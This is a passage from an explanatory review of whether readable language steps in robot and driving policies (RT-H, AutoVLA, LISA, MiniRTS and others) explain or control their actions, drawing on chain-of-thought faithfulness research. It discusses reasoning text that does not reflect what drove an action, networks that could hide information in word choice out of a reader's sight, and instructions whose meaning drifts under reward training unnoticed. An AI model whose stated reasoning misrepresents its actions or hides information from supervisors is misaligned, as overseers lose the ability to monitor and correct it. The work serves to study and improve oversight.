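# Do readable language steps make robot policies easier to understand and correct?

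## What a language intermediate is, and how to test whether it explains or controls a robot

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, and usually an instruction from a person, into the robot's next movements. In current research, it is a neural network trained mostly on recorded demonstrations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge amounts of text and images from the internet. Further training on robot data teaches it to output motor commands. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, credit the pretrained part with an understanding of objects and instructions that no robot dataset could supply alone. Many VLAs output a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, then take a new camera image and compute the next chunk.

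Nobody can look at the billions of numbers inside such a network and tell why the robot made a movement. But the network can already produce language, so several groups have trained policies to write something before the robot moves. The text may be a short motion phrase, the next step of a task, or a paragraph of reasoning (a reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought in many papers). Some policies produce a discrete code or a drawn path instead. All of these are called intermediates, meaning anything readable that the policy produces between its inputs and its action. Designers hope that a supervisor can read what the robot is about to do, and that changing the words will change the movement.

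### Where the text sits

Whether we can reasonably expect text to explain or control a robot's actions depends first on how the policy connects the two. Some policies generate the text first and use it to produce the action. RT-H, a Google DeepMind policy, generates a phrase such as "move arm forward" and then computes the movement from the phrase and the camera image. Anyone with access to the phrase can in principle rewrite it, which changes one of the inputs to the action.

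Other policies, such as the driving model OmniDrive, produce text and actions in parallel from the same inputs. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left OmniDrive out of their editing experiments in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because its path planner does not take the written reasoning as input. Editing that reasoning would therefore not change the car's route.

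The text can also come after the action, from a component that only describes decisions already made. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses components of this kind that learn from examples of good explanations. This training rewards text that convinces people, but doesn't guarantee that the text matches what the model did.

Text generated alongside or after an action is a post hoc explanation, meaning that it played no part in producing the action. Text generated before the action can also be post hoc. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a language model's reasoning does not cause its answer merely by coming first. Some designs are hard to classify, such as the driving model ORION, which generates several rounds of questions and answers about the scene but gives its planner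 a compressed numerical summary instead of the words.

### Why the action can ignore the text

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, write a policy with text before action as a product of two parts:

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | o, g, z)

Here o is the observation (the camera image), g is the goal (a task description in ordinary language), z is the intermediate, and a is the action. The vertical bar means "given". The high-level policy π_h assigns a probability to each possible text given the image and the task. The low-level policy π_l assigns a probability to each possible action given the image, the task and the text. Their product π is the probability that the whole policy produces both this text and this action.

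The action step π_l receives the text z and also o and g, the inputs used to produce that text. If the image and the instruction are enough to determine the movement, π_l may learn to depend little on z. In the extreme case, π_l(a | o, g, z) is the same for every z. The equation still holds in that case, because it is the chain rule of probability and is true of any policy that outputs a text and an action. It is therefore not evidence that the text affects the action.

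A strict bottleneck would look different:

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | z)

The action now depends on z alone, so the image can affect it only through the words. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, extend the idea to a trace with several steps, where each step depends only on the previous one and the action depends only on the last. They base a formal causal definition of a faithful trace on this chain. Under that definition, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn whatever the camera shows.

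Few people would want to control a robot arm through short phrases alone. "Move arm forward" doesn't specify the speed or exact direction, so Belkhale and colleagues also give the action step the image and the task to fill in those details. Without these inputs, a phrase would have to produce the same distribution of movements in every scene. A longer text could carry more detail, but it would take more time and be harder to read.

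Even a perfect bottleneck would guarantee only that the action goes through the string of words, not that it goes through their meaning. A network could in principle encode information in punctuation or word choice, where a human reader would never look. The architecture alone therefore settles very little, except where it rules out any influence from text to action, and the rest has to be tested by experiment.

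### Prediction, control and cause

Claims that a policy is "interpretable" tend to run together three questions that need separate tests.

The prediction question is whether reading z helps someone forecast a or work out afterwards what went wrong. The easiest measure is text-action agreement, the share of cases in which the action matches the unedited text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models, uses a better one. Other models predict the studied model's behaviour on related cases, once with its explanation and once without. The difference in accuracy, called the "simulatability gain", excludes what the observers could have guessed without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar before-and-after test to human users too.

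The intermediate z controls the robot if rewriting it changes the action a in the intended way. Testing this requires replacing the text of z while holding the other inputs fixed, then measuring how a changes.

The cause question is whether z reflects what actually produced a. Jacovi and Goldberg's terms for this are now standard. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached its decision, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility, because anyone who could already tell whether an explanation was faithful wouldn't need it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a court might trust a persuasive but unfaithful account of a model's prediction about reoffending. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any readable account of a large network simplifies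 it and will be inaccurate somewhere.

An explanation can help people predict a model's errors without showing what caused its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on. Foutter and colleagues make a related distinction for robots between functional reasoning, which improves performance, and faithful reasoning.

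A language step can also control a robot's action without giving the real reason for it, though this is less obvious. Suppose a car's trace mentions a pedestrian on the crossing and concludes that the car should slow down. According to Manalu and colleagues, this implies both that the reasoning contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a reason for it. Changing "slow down" to "speed up" tests only whether the text affects the action. The car might follow the changed text even if the pedestrian had played no part in its original decision and the real trigger was the brake lights of the car in front. To test whether the pedestrian matters, one has to remove the pedestrian from the image.

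*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the control question further for anyone who wants to use the text as a safety device. Correctability is whether a monitor can detect wrong reasoning and improve it. Actionability is whether the improved reasoning changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. The reasoning in the paper's two opening examples was correctable, but only the correction in the first, a driving case, was actionable. A driving model approaching a yellow left-turn arrow generated reasoning that called for acceleration because the light for straight-on traffic was green. When the researchers substituted reasoning that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the predicted path slowed, and its average distance from the reference path (for the best of six samples) fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. In the second example, a robot arm produced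 text wrongly stating that it had already grasped a box of cream cheese. The researchers corrected the text, but the next action chunk barely changed.

### A toy example

A robot's text can agree with its actions without affecting them, so agreement may mean little, even though it is easy to measure and persuasive to watch. For example, suppose a robot must reach for a cup that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. One part of the network uses the image to write "left" or "right", and another part uses the same image to move the arm. Each is correct 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and the text has no connection to the arm.

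The text and the action are both right in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. With only two options, they also match when both are wrong, so they agree 90.5% of the time. To an audience, the robot would appear to announce its intention and then carry it out about nine times in ten. If we swap every "left" and "right" in the text, the arm does exactly what it did before, and agreement drops to 9.5%.

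The text is useless for control, but it helps people predict what the arm will do if they can't see the table. Reading it raises their accuracy from 50% to 90.5%. Someone who can see the cup already predicts the arm with 95% accuracy and gains nothing from the text. A supervisor who only scans the text for mistakes will find one in just 5% of the cases where the arm goes wrong, because the text is usually right in those cases. A supervisor who compares the text with the arm's movement will find a mismatch in 95% of them, but will also get one false alarm for every real one. The text can therefore be useful as a separate check on the arm, even though it doesn't explain the arm's movement.

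Suppose next that an engineer improves the text until it is always right. Agreement between text and action rises from 90.5% to 95%, but the arm misses the cup as often as before. In Karnik and colleagues' terms, the reasoning was fully correctable but not actionable at all. Agreement is likely to be even higher in real networks, because text and action share most of the network and tend to reflect the same misreadings of images. These shared errors raise agreement without giving the text any influence over the action.

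AutoVLA, a driving VLA that writes out its reasoning first, is a rough counterpart to the toy robot. Manalu and colleagues found that it ended up on the side its text had stated in 187 of the 202 scenes where the text committed to left or right. When they replaced the stated decision with a contrary one from another scene, the path moved on average only 0.012 metres further than it did under a harmless rewording. Blanking the cameras moved it 2.37 metres. Having a language model rewrite the decision had a larger effect than the first edit, at 0.196 metres. AutoVLA therefore responds to its text slightly more than the toy robot does, but far too little for anyone to steer the car by editing that text.

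### What language-model research found

Researchers who study language models faced this problem earlier, and most of the robot tests are based on theirs. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. The results depended heavily on the task. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

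Later work has mostly confirmed that pattern. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a correct solution and had Gemma-2-9B continue from there. On grade-school mathematics, the model reached the right answer without acknowledging the error in 94.5% of cases. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error to a wrong answer in 40.9% of cases. Because the two sets had received different kinds of corruption, Jia and Mu also ran a comparison using only altered numbers. The share of errors that spread was still about sixteen times as high on the hard arithmetic as on the easy arithmetic.

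Measurements inside the networks support the same conclusion. On easy recall questions, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could extract the final answer from a model's internal activity well before a second model could find it in the written text. On graduate-level science questions the gap was smaller, and for one of their two main models the text and the internal activity tracked each other closely. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the answer often settles within a single step, and further reasoning then leaves its probability unchanged. If robot policies behave the same way, text should matter least when the image makes the right movement obvious, as it does in much everyday manipulation.

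*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel to an editable robot plan. Twelve models filled in a checklist, a query or a step-by-step record and then gave a verdict. In each task a fixed rule computes the verdict from this intermediate, so every edit had one correct result. The models' verdicts were often consistent with their own intermediates, but on three of the four datasets the share of consistent cases fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points, averaged over models, when the verdict also had to follow the edited version. The models generally followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that repaired one, which is the opposite of what a correction interface needs. The problem largely disappeared when the models passed the intermediate to an external tool that applied the rule, which comes close to installing a bottleneck.

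Other studies test whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Twelve open-weight models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer, depending on the model. But reasoning that omits the hint can still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces traces that don't mention the hint with three dots. If the answer then changes, the reasoning had some influence on it.

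Careful reading does not reliably show which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give the example of two self-checking sentences from one solution that look equally important. One did not change the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to judge which steps mattered did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable.

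The percentages in these experiments come from models older than today's best, several of them also small, and may not hold for other models. There is also no agreed test of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The dependence on task difficulty is the finding most likely to carry over to robots.

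### The controls a text edit needs

If a robot's arm moves differently after its text is replaced, that doesn't prove the text's meaning caused the change. The change might come from the software that inserts the text, from unfamiliar wording, or from the presence of any text at all. A good experiment includes edits that separate these possibilities.

| What replaces the policy's text | What a changed action would point to |
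| --- | --- |
| The same text, put back unaltered | A side effect of the editing procedure |
| A paraphrase with the same meaning | Sensitivity to wording |
| The same words shuffled, or filler such as dots | Sensitivity to particular words, or to unfamiliar input |
| Nothing | Dependence on having text there at all |
| A fluent text with a different decision | Control through meaning, if the effect clearly exceeds the others |

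Putting a policy's own text back in should change nothing. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this check in 24 experiments on three driving models and found a difference of exactly zero each time. Trinh and colleagues ran it at one state with a robot arm, and re-inserting the text shifted the first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest translation component. They did not measure how this affected task success. Small effects from that setup therefore deserve some suspicion, though large ones can still be credible.

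The paraphrase sets the baseline for everything else. Manalu and colleagues compute, for each scene s and each edit T,

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

where d is the distance between the path the model plans from the altered text and the path it plans from its own text. A model that twitches at any new wording gets no credit for understanding the edit.

Shuffling the text can reveal a subtler failure, in which the words affect the plan but not through their readable meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found a passage of ORION's own reasoning that shortened the car's planned path by an average of 0.437 metres when they inserted it while the road was empty. With the words in random order, which no reader could have understood as an instruction to brake, the path was still shortened by 0.429 metres.

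A similar check is to replace the text with filler or delete it. Deleting AutoVLA's text moved its path 0.45 metres more than paraphrasing it did, over twice the effect of the strongest change to the text's content in the same scenes. But a policy that has always had text in that slot may behave oddly when the slot is empty, so deletion alone can overstate how much the reasoning matters.

Many policies sample their actions, so two runs can differ even without an edit. To control for this, both driving studies used the same random seed for edited and unedited runs. The size of an edit's effect also needs a reference, such as how far the path moves when the camera input is blanked.

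Finally, an edit can fail even when the text does influence the robot, because a strong visual signal may mask that influence, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. If there is only one object on the table, the arm will probably go to it whatever the words are. Trinh and colleagues therefore ran their main experiment on ten simulated tasks that share a scene compatible with all ten goals, so only language identifies the right one.

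## RT-H: correcting a robot through short motion phrases

At every step, the RT-H policy produces a motion phrase that is about as short as a readable intermediate output can be. Belkhale and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford University presented RT-H at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2024. They argue that such phrases help a robot learn from varied demonstrations and give people an easy way to correct it.

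### Two prompts for one network

RT-H builds on RT-2, an earlier policy that computes actions directly from the image and the task. Both use the same vision-language model, which has 55 billion parameters. RT-H runs it twice for each movement:

1. The motion query combines the camera image with a prompt asking which skill the robot needs for the task. The network's output is the phrase.
2. The action query combines the image, the task and the phrase. The network's output is a row of whole numbers that specify how far to move and turn the gripper, and whether to open or close it.

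The motion query is π_h in the equation above, and the action query is π_l. Running them one after the other would double the delay, so Belkhale and colleagues trained the motion query to predict the phrase for the next step. The robot can then compute the current action and the next phrase at the same time. The drawback is that each action uses a phrase predicted from a slightly older image.

### Phrases computed from the movement

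Training the motion query requires a phrase for every step of 100,000 demonstrations. When people supplied these phrases, they disagreed on wording, misjudged when one movement ended and the next began, and got directions wrong because of the camera angle. RT-H therefore computes the phrases from the robot's recorded movements.

The procedure measures the change in nine quantities: three for arm position, three for arm rotation, two for the base and one for the gripper. It drops any change below a threshold and names the rest from largest to smallest. If the arm is mostly moving forward while the gripper starts to close, the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". These combinations yield over 2,500 phrases, though the number in active use seems to be closer to 256.

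A label computed this way predicts the action well because it is a rough copy of the action. Suppose an arm moves sideways by anything from 10 cm left to 10 cm right, with all distances equally likely. With no other information, the best guess is no movement, and the average squared error is 33.3 cm². Knowing the label "left" or "right" changes the best guess to 5 cm in that direction and reduces the error to 8.3 cm². The label removes three quarters of the error even though it contains no information about the scene.

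On held-out recordings from the Kitchen data, the older and simpler part of the training set, the average squared error was 30.2 for RT-2 and 24.9 for RT-H. When Belkhale and colleagues supplied the true phrase instead of the predicted one, RT-H's error fell to 17.9. No deployed robot could reach that figure, because the true phrase is derived from the movement the policy is supposed to predict.

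The error of 17.9 still shows that the phrase influences the action, at least when it suits the scene. Only the phrase was changed, and the actions moved closer to the recorded ones. If the action query had ignored the phrase, the error would have stayed at 24.9. These recordings can't show what happens when the phrase goes against the scene.

A more detailed phrase, such as "move arm forward slowly" instead of "move arm forward", would guide the action query better but be harder for the motion query to predict. Either extreme would result in something like RT-2. If every possible action had its own phrase, the motion query alone would determine the action, and if "move" were the only phrase, the action query would. Phrases that mention objects, such as "grasp the object handle", might be more useful to people, but the robot's joint data doesn't show what it was reaching for, so labelling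 them would take human annotators or reliable object tracking. Belkhale and colleagues leave the best level of detail open.

### What 80 trials can distinguish

For the main test on a real robot, the team picked eight of the hardest tasks in the data, including opening and closing a pistachio jar, putting a bowl under a cereal dispenser and pulling a napkin out of its holder. Each policy attempted each task ten times. RT-2 succeeded in 20 of its 80 attempts (25%) and RT-H in 32 of 80 (40%).

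The 95% Wilson intervals, which the paper also uses, put the true success rate between 17% and 35% for RT-2 and between 30% and 51% for RT-H. A similar calculation puts the gap between them at roughly zero to 29 points. RT-H is probably better than RT-2 on these tasks, but the trials provide little information about how much better. RT-H's lead on six of the eight tasks is weak evidence about any one of them, since five successes in ten attempts would fit a true rate as low as 24% or as high as 76%.

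Other results support the same conclusion. Over 50 trials with unfamiliar objects, RT-H succeeded 65% of the time and RT-2 55%, a difference that would be unconvincing alone. The validation errors are based on far more data, but a smaller error on recorded steps doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete a task such as putting the lid on the jar.

### What the words add

RT-H may have outperformed RT-2 because its intermediate step is expressed in words, or simply because it has an intermediate step. Belkhale and colleagues trained two variants to find out. The first, RT-H-OneHot, replaces each distinct phrase with an arbitrary whole number. It did much worse than RT-H. The team concludes that the structure of language matters. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, but the numbers that replace them don't reflect that similarity.

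The second variant makes that conclusion less secure. RT-H-Cluster sorts the recorded actions into 256 groups by similarity and uses the group numbers as its intermediate step. These numbers are just as arbitrary, yet this variant did only slightly worse than RT-H overall and better on the two jar tasks, which were the hardest. The team suggests that the groups follow the data more finely than the phrases do, which helps with precise movements. Words clearly beat numbers when both divide the movements in the same way, but a better division without words recovered most of the loss. Words therefore look helpful but replaceable for performance. (A section below covers learned codes without words.) They are much harder to replace for correction, because an operator who sees that the arm is too low wouldn't know which group number to enter.

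Words also helped the robot learn in two later policies, although neither gives anyone a phrase to read. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA's language part to predict phrases with amounts, such as "move left 5 cm", which they also computed from recorded movements. On a robot from the training data, this policy did about 15 points better than a matched policy that learned FAST tokens, a compressed, wordless code for movements. On three unfamiliar robots, the policy with phrases had a success rate above 50%, about twice that of the strongest alternative. In *EgoLAP*, Zha, Grover and colleagues (2026) added video of human hands to the training. The robot completed an average of 44.5% of its tasks' steps with phrases, 35.2% with FAST tokens and 18.0% with another wordless code.

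In both systems, the part of the network that computes the action doesn't receive the phrase as input, and it is the only part that runs when the robot is in use. The phrases are used only in training, where they improve the network's internal representation of movement. The same effect could partly explain RT-H's 15-point lead over RT-2, so that lead isn't evidence that the phrase steers the robot.

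Speed is one reason to drop the motion phrase. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes a policy that keeps it. The network generates a subtask, then a rough direction such as "move down and slightly forward", and then the movement itself as text. In a comparison by Zha and colleagues, that policy runs at 0.2 cycles per second and LAP runs at 25.

### Correcting the robot while it moves

To correct RT-H live, an operator watches the robot and can choose to see the current phrase on a screen. When something is going wrong, they press a key, then type a new phrase or use a shortcut for a common one. The software replaces the predicted phrase in the action query with this one, and the network computes the movement from the new phrase, the image and the task. At regular intervals the operator can enter another phrase, keep the current one or hand control back.

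In one example on the project page, RT-H moved its arm too low to grasp the lid of the jar, so the operator told it to move up before it hit the jar. In another, the gripper stopped short of the bowl, and the operator told it to move further forward. With such corrections, RT-H's success rate on the eight tasks was nearly perfect. It also managed tasks it had never seen, such as unstacking cups, where it picked up the cups without help and needed the operator's phrases only for the remaining steps.

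This is good evidence that a person and RT-H can do the tasks together. It is weaker evidence that RT-H follows any particular phrase, because an operator who sees the arm go the wrong way can try another phrase. Belkhale and colleagues show the robot following phrases that don't fit its task, including one that moves the arm away from a jar it is supposed to close. But they give only illustrated examples, without counting how often the arm followed such phrases or making the control edits described in the previous section.

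Zhai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Motion Coordinate for Language-Steerable and Force-Responsive Manipulation*, ran such a count on other policies, with 7,520 edits for each. They kept the images, the robot's state and the random noise fixed, changed only the instruction, and computed where the arm would end up. One policy was π0.5, a widely used VLA that they had fine-tuned on their own robot's data. When the instruction named a single direction, the arm ended up on the requested side 50.5% of the time. But it was often heading there anyway, and the words shifted it the requested way in only 18.3% of cases, compared with the movement it planned with no instruction.

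Zhai and colleagues' own policy, AMC, scored 80.2% and 74.5% on the same two measures. It was first trained with the cameras blanked, so only the words and the arm's position could determine the movement. RT-H may well do better than the fine-tuned π0.5, because its action query received a motion phrase with every training example. But without a comparison against an empty or unedited prompt, nobody can tell how much of RT-H's compliance came from the scene.

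Making a robot more responsive to words can also make it less skilled. Another method in the same study, which amplifies the instruction's influence on the action, raised the 18.3% figure to 39.2% but cut progress on a fruit-sorting task from 82.7% to 54.5%. AMC improved both measures, so this trade-off isn't inevitable.

Short phrases are usable because they depend partly on the scene. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to accept several styles of command, including motions, subtasks and points in the image. A human operator then directed it, waiting at least two seconds between commands to avoid steering every movement by hand. With all styles available, the operator completed nearly every task. When the operator was limited to one style, motions worked best.

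This seems to be because "move left" typically sent the gripper left and down, towards something it could pick up, rather than straight left. With two objects on that side, the same command could take it to either. RT-H should suffer less from this ambiguity because its action query also includes the task, while Chen and colleagues' policy receives only the command.

Neither experiment shows how well an ordinary user would do. Chen and colleagues call their operator an "oracle" and treat the result as an upper bound. Belkhale and colleagues write that correcting RT-H takes only a keyboard or a microphone, but they don't report who the operators were, how many there were or how long they had practised. In the acknowledgements they thank several people for helping with data collection and robot evaluation, so the operators were probably experienced staff. They also concede that the method can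 frustrate operators. If the operator enters "move arm left" to bring the arm over a bowl and the arm overshoots, correcting by phrase can be slower than driving the robot by hand.

### Learning from the corrections

The team used the operators' corrections as training data so that operators would not have to keep repeating them. It collected 30 corrected episodes for each of the eight tasks, keeping only the successful ones, and trained the motion query on the operators' phrases. The action query needed no new examples, because it could already turn "move arm up" into a suitable movement. Each corrected example appeared about 50 times as often in training as an ordinary one.

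For comparison, the team corrected RT-2 by teleoperation. An operator took over the arm using virtual-reality equipment, and the team then trained RT-2 on the operator's movements. The team also trained a third policy, a version of RT-H, on both the corrected phrases and the movements that followed from them.

| Policy | What it learned from | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
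| RT-H | Corrected phrases | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H | Corrected phrases and the resulting movements | 40% | 49% |
| RT-2 | Teleoperated movements | 25% | 13% |

The rise from 40% to 63% (32 of 80 attempts to 50 of 80) is the paper's best-supported success-rate result. The Wilson confidence intervals, 30% to 51% and 52% to 72%, do not overlap. Success fell on only one task, placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl.

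The comparison with teleoperation is less convincing. Belkhale and colleagues report that RT-H ended up 50 points ahead of RT-2, but it was already 15 points ahead before any corrections. RT-H's improvement added 23 points to the gap, and RT-2's decline added the other 12.

The team suggests that RT-2's performance declined because it had little data per task and only one round of correction, and because human teleoperation produces movements unlike those in the original training data. The first two conditions also applied to RT-H, so they can explain the difference only if phrases are easier to learn from, which is the claim at issue. The third is plausible, since RT-H's corrected movements came from RT-H. But the middle row of the table suggests that familiar movements aren't enough. Training RT-H on its own movements seems to have limited its performance, and the team noticed that it barely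 moved in situations where its corrected movements had been small. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not training the action query on the corrections.

The comparison was fair in that both policies learned from the same number of episodes and the operators corrected each policy's own mistakes. But the two conditions differed in the starting policy, in how people gave the corrections and in which part of the policy learned from them. Both used the same 50-fold emphasis, which may suit a few hundred phrases better than raw movements. Teleoperated corrections halved the robot's success rate, which suggests that something probably went wrong with the method, so the 13% is a poor guide to what they could achieve with careful tuning.

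The labelling procedure can turn any movement into a phrase, including a teleoperated one. The team could therefore have run a cleaner test by correcting RT-H through teleoperation, converting the movements into phrases, and training only the motion query on them. If that had worked as well as typed phrases, the advantage would come from the kind of data the robot learns from rather than from how people correct it.

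### What a reader learns from "move arm left"

Belkhale and colleagues also say the phrases make RT-H's behaviour interpretable. This is fair for the direction of the next movement, but the phrases are less informative about how far the arm will move. In the recorded demonstrations, steps labelled "move arm right" averaged 6.9 units to the right, with a standard deviation of 7.3. The arm often turned at the same time, which the phrase leaves out. Because RT-H produces a new phrase at every step, a supervisor gets little warning before the arm moves.

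RT-H illustrates interpretability with the oatmeal task, the one where performance got worse. The robot often grasped the packet and then froze, repeatedly producing "close gripper". Anyone could see that it was stuck, but the phrase also let an engineer trace the fault to the motion query, because the action query was doing what the phrase described. The engineer then knows which half of the policy to retrain and can propose "move arm up" as the next correction.

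The phrase did not show why the motion query kept producing it. The team could only suspect that "close gripper" was slightly too common among the corrections. The same problem arises in ordinary use. A robot might produce "move arm left" because it is reaching for the bowl, avoiding the cereal dispenser or mistaking something else for the bowl. The phrase would be the same in each case, so an observer would have to wait to see where the arm went to know whether the robot had misidentified the object.

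Zha and colleagues make the same point about the phrases in EgoLAP, which specify a motion but not why it suits the situation. They tried to supply the reasons by having Google's Gemini write short rationales for part of the training data, covering things like what the hand was touching and what the movement would achieve. Training on these rationales raised average progress on the real robot from 44.5% to 80.1%. But they gave Gemini the correct motion before it wrote each rationale, so the rationales explain demonstrations after the fact, and the finished robot doesn't produce any of its own.

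## Skill codes, learned instructions and drawn paths

RT-H's motion phrases have a stable meaning because a fixed rule computes them from recorded movements. In other designs, the meaning of the intermediate steps depends partly on training. The network may develop its own symbols, or start with human instructions and gradually change how it uses them. These symbols and instructions stay readable only if something in the training ties them to their meaning.

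### LISA: skills the network defines for itself

In *LISA*, Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022) trained a network that learned its own symbols for skills. The training data were demonstrations from a grid-world game and a simulated robot arm, each paired with an instruction such as "close drawer". The demonstrations had no labels showing where one skill ended and the next began, so the network had to learn how to divide tasks into skills.

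One part of the network, the skill predictor, takes the instruction and the observations so far and outputs a list of 16 numbers, y. An operation called vector quantisation then replaces y with the closest entry in a small table, the codebook:

z = the entry z_k for which the distance ‖y − z_k‖ is smallest

This resembles rounding a number to the nearest ten, except that training sets the points to round to. Each codebook entry moves towards the average of the lists rounded to it, so it settles in the middle of a cluster of similar cases. The robot arm's codebook had 20 entries, each serving as a skill.

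The other part of the network computes the movement from the current code and the observations. It does not receive the instruction. LISA picks a new code every ten steps, so the instruction can influence a 20-step episode only through two choices from 20 codes, or 400 combinations. The image is not limited in this way, because this part of the network also receives it directly.

The codes are only numbers, so Garg and colleagues had to find words for them afterwards. They ran the trained policy on test instructions, noted which codes it used, and credited every word of an instruction to each of those codes. They concede that this is noisy, because they couldn't tell which words belonged to which code. The labels were clear for the robot arm, whose tasks share few words. In the grid world, which has a small vocabulary, several codes got the same words.

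To see whether a label described behaviour, the team held one code fixed for a whole episode. Code 14, whose words suggested closing the drawer, made the arm close the drawer from a range of starting conditions. This test edits the intermediate representation directly and is the paper's best evidence that the codes control the robot, although the paper gives no success rate for it. A clear label doesn't guarantee a working skill. Another code was associated with the words "turn faucet left", but LISA's success rate on that instruction was 0% in the breakdown by task (the two results may come from different training runs).

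Once the codes have labels, a person can choose them in place of the skill predictor. For "close drawer and turn faucet right", the team ran code 14 for 20 steps and then code 2 for 20 more. One attempt they show worked. In another, the arm closed the drawer, then pulled it open again while trying to turn the faucet. They report that planning by hand works less well than the trained predictor, because the codes depend on the situation as well as the words, and people can interpret only the words. The predictor completed only 20.9% of unfamiliar two-part instructions, compared with 13.3% for a similar network without codes.

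The codes also didn't divide up the tasks as a person might. The team had hoped for separate codes for colours and directions, which LISA could recombine to move a white mug to the right even if its training examples had shown only a black one moving that way. No such codes appeared, and nothing in the training required them.

How often a code appears is a poor guide to its importance. *Prism* (2026) tested this on a program that plays the board game Go using a set of discrete concepts. Replacing the program's moves with random ones whenever its most common concept was active, in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Doing the same for a concept active in 15.4% of positions cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%.

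### MiniRTS: instructions that lose their ordinary meaning

Training on instructions written by people avoids the labelling problem. For *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019), Hu and colleagues had pairs of people play MiniRTS, a strategy game about building an army and destroying the opponent's base. One player wrote instructions such as "attack with dragon", and the other carried them out. Two networks then learned these roles from about 76,000 examples. The instructor network chooses an instruction, and the executor network uses it and the state of the game to give each unit orders.

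Copying people limits the executor to their level of play. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) therefore trained both networks further using only a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The win rate against simple rule-based opponents rose from 30.3% to 65.7%.

But the reward doesn't depend on what the instructions mean. If the instructor asks for a "swordman" whenever the army needs a spearman, and the executor builds a spearman, the pair plays as well as one that uses the words correctly. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that confused them with swordmen did unexpectedly well, and the meaning of "swordman" shifted more than that of other words. Jacob and colleagues call this semantic drift. A supervisor reading the instructions would see nothing odd, because the instructor could choose only from the 500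 most common human instructions.

They explain the mechanism with a game that has two pictures, two messages and two buttons. The instructor sees a picture and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and θ_E the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both use the ordinary meaning or both reverse it:

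success = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

Training changes θ_I in proportion to θ_E − ½, and θ_E in proportion to θ_I − ½, so whichever starts further from ½ determines the direction in which both end up moving. Suppose the executor is right more often than not (θ_E = 0.6) but the instructor is usually wrong (θ_I = 0.3). Because the two add up to less than 1, both fall to zero. The pair then succeeds every time, but the executor pushes blue when the instruction is "push red".

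The remedy is to train one executor with several instructors that have different tasks. In the button game, a second task, with its own instructor, swaps which button is correct for each picture. If both instructors start with the same bad habit, they push the executor in opposite directions and the effects cancel. The words then keep their meaning if θ_E starts above ½. The proof covers only networks with one adjustable number each, so the team also tested the idea in MiniRTS by training a shared executor on three versions of the game that differed in the units' strengths.

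For the more direct of their two measures of drift, they told an executor to build a named unit and recorded what it built. They then added up the share of wrong builds for each unit named. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one version of the game and 1.98 for the shared one. If the total covers all six kinds of unit, the first executor built the wrong one about half the time and the shared one about a third of the time. The shared executor was therefore still unreliable. Without a figure from before the reward training, it is unclear how much of the mismatch was drift.

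The other measure paired each executor with an instructor that had only copied people. The shared executor won 60.7% of games and the single-version one 48.4%. But the shared executor also did better with its own instructor, at 76.5% against 65.7%, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Swapping instructors lowered their win rates by similar amounts, 15.8 and 17.3 points. The words still mattered, since in another version of the game the shared executor won 88.3% of games with a trained instructor and 33.2% with a random one.

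A simpler protection is to leave the executor unchanged. The RT-H team did this by training only the motion query on corrections, so "move arm up" kept its old meaning, but the executor can't improve this way. Reward training has also improved driving models without improving their text, as a later section describes.

### Concepts with human labels

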